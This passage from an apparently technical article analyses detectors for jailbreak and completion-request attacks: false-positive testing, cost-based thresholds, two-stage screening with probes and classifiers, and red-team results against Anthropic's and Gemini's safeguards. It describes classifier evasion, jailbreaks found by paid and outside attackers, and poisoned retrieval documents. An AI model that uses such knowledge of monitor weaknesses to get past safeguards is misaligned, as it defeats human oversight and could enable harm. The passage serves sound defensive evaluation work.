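Suppose the detector flags 1% of the harmless direct questions and 6% of the harmless cards. The form then raises the false positive rate by five percentage points. If the detector flags 60% of the harmful cards, its discrimination (the difference between its flag rates on harmful and harmless cards) is 54 points. It must be using more than the blanks, because a detector that responded only to the form would flag both kinds of card equally often.

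Pairing also makes the result more reliable, because each task serves as its own comparison. Suppose the detector flags 3 of 500 harmless tasks in both forms, 27 only as cards and 2 only as direct questions. If the form made no difference, the 29 tasks flagged in only one form should split about evenly. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 1 in 600,000 for a split this uneven.

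Testing a few hundred tasks would reveal a large effect but could not establish a very low false-positive rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent harmless prompts with none flagged.

A direct question is also shorter than a recipe card, so the detector might respond to length or layout instead of the blanks. To help separate these effects, the tester could add a third version that fills in the card and asks the model to proofread it, which keeps the layout but removes the blanks. If the detector flagged the completed card as often as the one with blanks, the blanks would not be the cause.

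*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) already uses parts of this design. It tests detectors on 100 harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same topics, each in plain text and in several encodings.

Shire and Kim reformatted 333 harmless prompts from a difficult set about security and AI. They wrapped each prompt in a data format, surrounded it with other text, or put a system-style heading before it. Their three detectors flagged between 78% and 81% of the reformatted prompts, compared with 38% to 47% of the full set they came from. Shire and Kim don't give the rate for the same 333 prompts before the changes, so the two groups aren't directly matched. The headings may also have made some of the prompts look more like real attacks. Even so, the increase is large enough to suggest that layout alone can produce many false positives.

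### Training on harmless look-alikes

Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the detector's training data may reduce false positives. For completion requests, these would include leases, worksheets, stubs and checklists, so that the detector no longer flags a prompt just because it contains a blank. InjecGuard's results show that this can work for trigger words, at least on a test that resembles the added prompts.

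Shire and Kim tested whether the benefit extends to other prompts. They added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data of two detectors, DeBERTa and DistilBERT. They then tested the detectors on 600 new prompts written to similar guidelines and on 872 prompts on related topics from public collections, including real chats. They trained each version five times, and these are the averages:

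| Detector | Test prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | Public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written by the researchers | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Training on the added prompts nearly eliminated errors on similar prompts but made little difference on prompts from other sources. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts varied too much across the five runs to be statistically significant. Results were about the same with 100, 200, 300 and 419 added prompts.

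Changing the threshold could not replace the extra training. Before that training, DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or higher, so a moderately higher threshold would still have flagged them. No threshold kept the false-positive rate on the public prompts below 10% while maintaining an F1 score of 0.95 on the main test.

The way the prompts were constructed partly explains the flags. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that assigned the model a role, set up an imaginary situation or told it to run something, compared with 25% of the others. A teacher who writes "Act as an examiner and complete the answer key" assigns the model a role, so DeBERTa might flag the prompt even if the teacher removed the blanks.

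Training a detector on safe prompts with the structure and tone of attacks might also help it catch new attacks. *Zero-shot detection of jailbreaking attempts in LLMs* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at BRAC University, reports that this training raised accuracy on unseen jailbreaks from 62.22% to 73.33%. Both percentages are consistent with a test of only 45 prompts, which would make the gain five prompts. The test set seems to have contained only attacks, so the result doesn't measure false positives.

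The remedy is therefore worth using, but mainly for the kinds of task that the developer has collected. A hundred worksheets written by the developer's own staff may do little for real teachers, whose worksheets have different layouts and mistakes. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts from the public collections would have fixed the errors there. Training on such prompts seems more promising, and for a detector of completion requests it would mean collecting real forms from the service's users, with their permission.

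The developer would also need harmful examples in the same forms. If every lease in the training data were harmless, the detector could learn that leases are safe and miss a harmful request written into one.

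## Combining weak signals into a decision

Blanks and completion wording are each weak evidence of an attack, so a detector usually has to combine them with other signals. The operator then has to decide how strong the combined evidence must be before the service acts. No published study seems to have measured either step for completion requests, and the available test results come from other kinds of attack.

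### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose blanks appear in 20% of attacks and 5% of legitimate prompts, a likelihood ratio of 4. Completion wording appears in 30% of attacks and 10% of legitimate prompts, a ratio of 3. If the two signals are independent within each group, 6% of attacks and 0.5% of legitimate prompts have both. The ratio for the pair is 12, the product of 4 and 3.

In practice these signals often occur together, because someone who pastes in a form with blanks usually asks the model to fill it in. In the extreme case, every prompt with a blank also has completion wording. Both signals then appear in 20% of attacks and 5% of legitimate prompts, and the ratio for the pair is only 4. The general formula is

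$$LR(s_1, s_2) = LR(s_1) \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid s_1, \text{attack})}{P(s_2 \mid s_1, \text{legitimate})}$$

where $s_1$ is the blank and $s_2$ the wording. If 90% of attacks with blanks and 60% of legitimate prompts with blanks have completion wording, the last factor is 1.5 and the ratio for the pair is 6. Multiplying 4 by 3 would overstate the evidence by a factor of two.

A developer can avoid double-counting two signals that often occur together by measuring how often the pair appears in jailbreak prompts and in ordinary ones. This becomes impractical with many signals, since ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 combinations. Logistic regression is a common compromise that fits all the weights together, so two signals that nearly always coincide divide the weight between them.

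A naive Bayesian classifier treats the signals as independent. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) notes that such classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but tend to rank examples correctly. He therefore recommends finding the decision threshold by experiment.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a prompt is an attack, $B$ the cost of blocking a legitimate prompt and $M$ the cost of missing an attack. Blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$, and allowing the prompt has an expected cost of $pM$. Blocking is cheaper when

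$$(1-p)B < pM, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to security alerts. It treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose one service is a homework tutor that withholds finished answers, while another answers questions about hazardous subjects. A student wrongly blocked by the tutor may be unable to do the assignment, but a jailbreak prompt missed by the second service could contribute to serious harm.

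| | Homework tutor | Hazardous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false block | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of a miss | 1 | 99 |
| Blocking threshold | 80% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio needed, with one attack per 1,000 legitimate prompts | 4,000 | About 10 |

A prompt with both a blank and completion wording has a 1.2% probability of being an attack if the ratio is 12, and 0.4% if it is 4. The tutor should allow the prompt either way. The hazardous-subjects service, which has a 1% threshold, would block it if the developer multiplied the ratios to get 12, but allow it if the developer recognised that the wording added no evidence and used 4. The error could affect many people, because at that threshold the service may block up to 99 harmless prompts for each attack it stops.

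For a general assistant, the harm from a missed jailbreak varies with the subject. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which may sensibly refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud depends on the amount. An assistant could similarly use a lower threshold for flagging prompts about laboratory procedures than for prompts about recipes, but its detector would have to recognise the subject as well as the blanks.

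#### When the score is not a probability

The rule fails if the operator uses a raw detector score as $p$. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate prompts, and it scores a prompt 0.9. If that is the correct probability for the training data, the odds that the prompt is an attack are 9 to 1. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 legitimate prompts, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.9%. The tutor would wrongly block the prompt if it used the uncorrected score.

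Elkan gives a general formula for this correction. It assumes that only the proportion of attacks has changed, and that the attacks and non-attacks themselves still resemble those in the training data. That assumption is doubtful for detectors that do badly on unfamiliar datasets.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found a severe failure of this kind in filters for poisoned documents, which attackers plant for a model to retrieve. None of the defences they surveyed set its threshold according to the harm expected in a particular service. They built a filter that did, using the same cost rule, and tested it on medical documents after removing length as a clue to which ones were poisoned. The AUC was still 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents at its chosen threshold, compared with 32.1% at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents. The ranking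 was still useful, but the scores no longer matched the probabilities that the cost rule needs.

### Detection in two stages

A service can limit the cost of judging content by using a cheap screen to choose which prompts a more capable judge reads:

1. The screen scores every prompt.
2. The service lets prompts with low scores through.
3. It sends the rest to the judge, which assesses what the completion would disclose.
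4. The service blocks a prompt only if the judge also flags it.

Suppose the screen catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of legitimate prompts. The judge catches 90% of the attacks it receives and flags 1% of the legitimate prompts it receives. For 100 attacks and 100,000 legitimate prompts, the expected numbers are:

| | Attacks | Legitimate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the service | 100 | 100,000 |
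| Sent to the judge | 95 | 5,000 |
| Blocked | 85.5 | 50 |

The two-stage system has an overall detection rate of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. About 5% of the prompts reach the judge. If one judgement takes 100 times as much compute as one screening, the system uses about 6% of the compute needed to judge every prompt.

The likelihood ratios are 19 for the screen and 90 for the judge, which multiply to 1,710 for the whole system. Multiplying them is correct here because the judge's error rates apply to prompts that the screen has already flagged. Testing the judge on ordinary prompts could give a misleading result, since the screen would send the judge mostly difficult ones. If the judge flagged 10% of the legitimate prompts it received instead of 1%, the system would block 500 of them and precision would fall from 63% to 15%.

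The judge also can't catch attacks that the screen misses, so overall detection can't exceed 95% in this example. A screen that looked only for blanks would limit detection to 20% if only 20% of attacks had them. Blanks can count toward the screen's score, but the screen shouldn't require them before sending a prompt to the judge.

### *Constitutional Classifiers++*

Anthropic tested a two-stage system on real traffic and against paid attackers. Cunningham and colleagues started with the exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with its prompt. They had found that requests hidden from a prompt classifier often became detectable once the model started to answer. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. In a test, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

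#### From one classifier to two stages

To reduce computation, the researchers first put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller classifier needed about a third as much computation and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. This design used 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient large classifier rather than from using two stages.

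In the final system, a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier. It scores each token from activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one unusual token would be less likely to trigger it. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful:

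$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'} / \tau)}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. This weighting matters when harmful and harmless replies begin in the same way. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening as suspicious, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. The same problem can arise with a completed procedure whose early steps are routine.

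#### Combining the two scores

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system averages the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Both scores are logits, or log-odds. If each is 2, their average is also 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. Adding them would give 4, or odds of about 55 to 1. Like multiplying likelihood ratios, adding the scores can count the same evidence twice.

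The probe and classifier complement each other because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, which is a reason not to let it block anything by itself.

#### Cost, refusals and attacks

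These are Anthropic's own figures for the four systems. Computing cost is relative to the older pair of separate prompt and reply classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
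| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system adds by far the least computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the increase at about 1% for Claude Opus 4. Two of the earlier designs refused less traffic, but the time periods and protected models differed, so the small differences in refusals may not come from the classifiers.

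The 0.05% refusal rate covers all queries, although the summary describes it as the rate on harmless ones. Anthropic measured it in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment normally scores traffic without affecting the replies, so the figure is weak evidence of how refusals would affect users. The second stage flagged about 1% of the exchanges that the probe sent it.

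Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, so Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the paper also defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and the vulnerability must have worked on at least six of the eight.

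There is only weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the two-classifier version. At the two-classifier version's rate, attackers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, so they would find one or none about half the time by chance. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks in the two-classifier version, using considerable effort and automated tools. The final system may have similar weaknesses that the paid attackers didn't find.

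Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks. Testing the classifiers on their own would not reveal these bugs, so an operator needs to test the complete service.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A screen can also decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones for further review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested this design on requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A language model judges the prompts in between.

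Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, and cost about one-fiftieth as much as having Flash judge every prompt. The saving is better established than the reduction in error, because the margins of error overlap widely and the researchers used the test data to trace the relationship between cost and error.

Their error measure shows how an operator's priorities affect a detector. It gives a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The weight on ordinary traffic is high partly because attacks are rare. If there were one attack per 1,000 ordinary prompts, one miss would count about as much as 100 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

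The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. An operator who gave leases and worksheets a similarly low weight might accept a high false-positive rate for people who use them.

A smaller test suggests that screening prompts before a judge assesses them does not necessarily improve accuracy. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. At one threshold, the screen detected 88.9% of attacks and flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold raised these rates to 95.5% and 16.2%. The combined system detected 94.4% of attacks, but the judge alone detected more at a similar false-positive rate. The combined system's advantage was that the judge had to assess only about a third of the prompts.

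### Responses short of blocking

A service has options besides blocking a prompt or answering it in full. Suppose a customer asks the restaurant chain's assistant to complete a recipe card for the house sauce, with blanks for the secret ingredients, the serving size and the storage time.

| Response | What the assistant does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Waits for a better classifier or a person to check the card | Delay and the cost of review |
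| Clarifying question | Asks whether the customer wants an ordinary tomato sauce recipe | An extra turn, and the answer may be untrue |
| Partial answer | Fills in the serving size and storage time | It must identify which blanks are sensitive |
| Logging | Answers and records the prompt for later analysis | The secret may already be out |

#### Closer review

Review is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is neither very low nor very high. If a review costs $r$ and always reaches the right decision, it is cheaper than both allowing and blocking when

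$$\frac{r}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{B}$$

With $r = 0.2$, the hazardous-subjects service should review prompts with a probability between about 0.2% and 80%. The prompt with a blank and completion wording falls within that range whether its probability is 0.4% or 1.2%, so the service can send it to review without first working out how much the signals overlap. The tutor should review only prompts between 20% and 95%, so it would let this one through. Reviewer mistakes would narrow both ranges.

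A low block rate can conceal a large number of reviews. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, a study of software that grants or denies access, gives an extreme example. One system in the 2026 study denied only 0.005% of valid requests but sent 75.7% of them for review. The study combines the two as

$$C(\lambda) = \text{denial rate} + \lambda \times \text{review rate}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of a review relative to a denial. Which system came out best changed five times as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to about 0.21. For a chatbot, a second classifier might cause a barely noticeable delay, while a person might take hours, so the operator should report blocks and reviews separately.

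#### Questions, partial answers and logs

No study appears to have compared clarifying questions, partial answers and logging as responses to suspicious completion requests, so their relative merits have to be inferred from what each one does.

A clarifying question is most useful when the assistant doesn't know what text the user wants. The answer is weaker evidence of the user's purpose, because an attacker can give the same explanation as a legitimate user, so the assistant should still judge the completion afterward.

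A partial answer keeps the service more useful, but only if the form has parts the assistant can safely complete. If the secret ingredients are the only blanks, a partial answer amounts to a refusal. The assistant should also mark what it left out, so that users don't mistake an incomplete procedure for a complete one. Yuan and colleagues' training method encourages models to give the safe part of an answer themselves, which may make a separate block unnecessary.

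Logging a prompt hardly affects legitimate users at the time and can help connect jailbreak attempts spread over several conversations. It suits the tutor better than the hazardous-subjects service, where a single reply could do serious harm. But stored prompts may contain private information, such as the names in a lease.

### Measured trade-offs between safety and usefulness

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that reducing the risk from harmful content always makes a guardrail less useful in some other way. They tested commercial services, trained classifiers and prompted language models on attacks and on harmless prompts. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the tested products.

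The table shows F1 scores (higher is better) for some of the systems. PHTest contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while SAGE and WildJailbreak test whether a system detects attacks. The times are averages from the attack tests.

| System | PHTest | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.20 s |
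| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.778 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.821 | 0.983 | 0.895 | 1.86 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.909 | 1.47 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.895 | 8.59 s |

Azure had a perfect score on the harmless prompts and almost the lowest possible score on SAGE, as a detector that rarely flagged anything would. The Gemini results are more informative because they compare the same model with and without instructions to reason step by step. The instructions improved its scores on attacks but reduced its score on harmless prompts and made it slower.

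F1 scores make the cost to legitimate users look smaller than it is. If every prompt in a test set is harmless and the detector allows a share $a$ of them, the usual formula gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}, \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

If PHTest contains only harmless prompts, the drop in Gemini's F1 score from 0.963 to 0.821 means that its false-positive rate rose from about 7% to 30%. Bedrock's F1 score was 0.112 on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection in which many prompts ask the model to play a role. The same calculation implies that Bedrock flagged about 94% of the prompts in the collection.

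Some detectors and instructions are better than others, so improving safety does not always reduce usefulness. GPT-4o with detailed instructions did better than Claude with step-by-step reasoning on both PHTest and WildJailbreak, and took about a sixth of the time, although Claude did slightly better on SAGE. Mistral Large scored lower on both PHTest and WildJailbreak when asked to reason step by step than when given only detailed instructions.

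Changing a single detector's threshold involves a trade-off, but Kumar and colleagues did not compare each system at several thresholds. In their comparison, Enkrypt AI's product had a perfect score on long jailbreaks and the next best system scored 0.840, but the researchers created the test set themselves.
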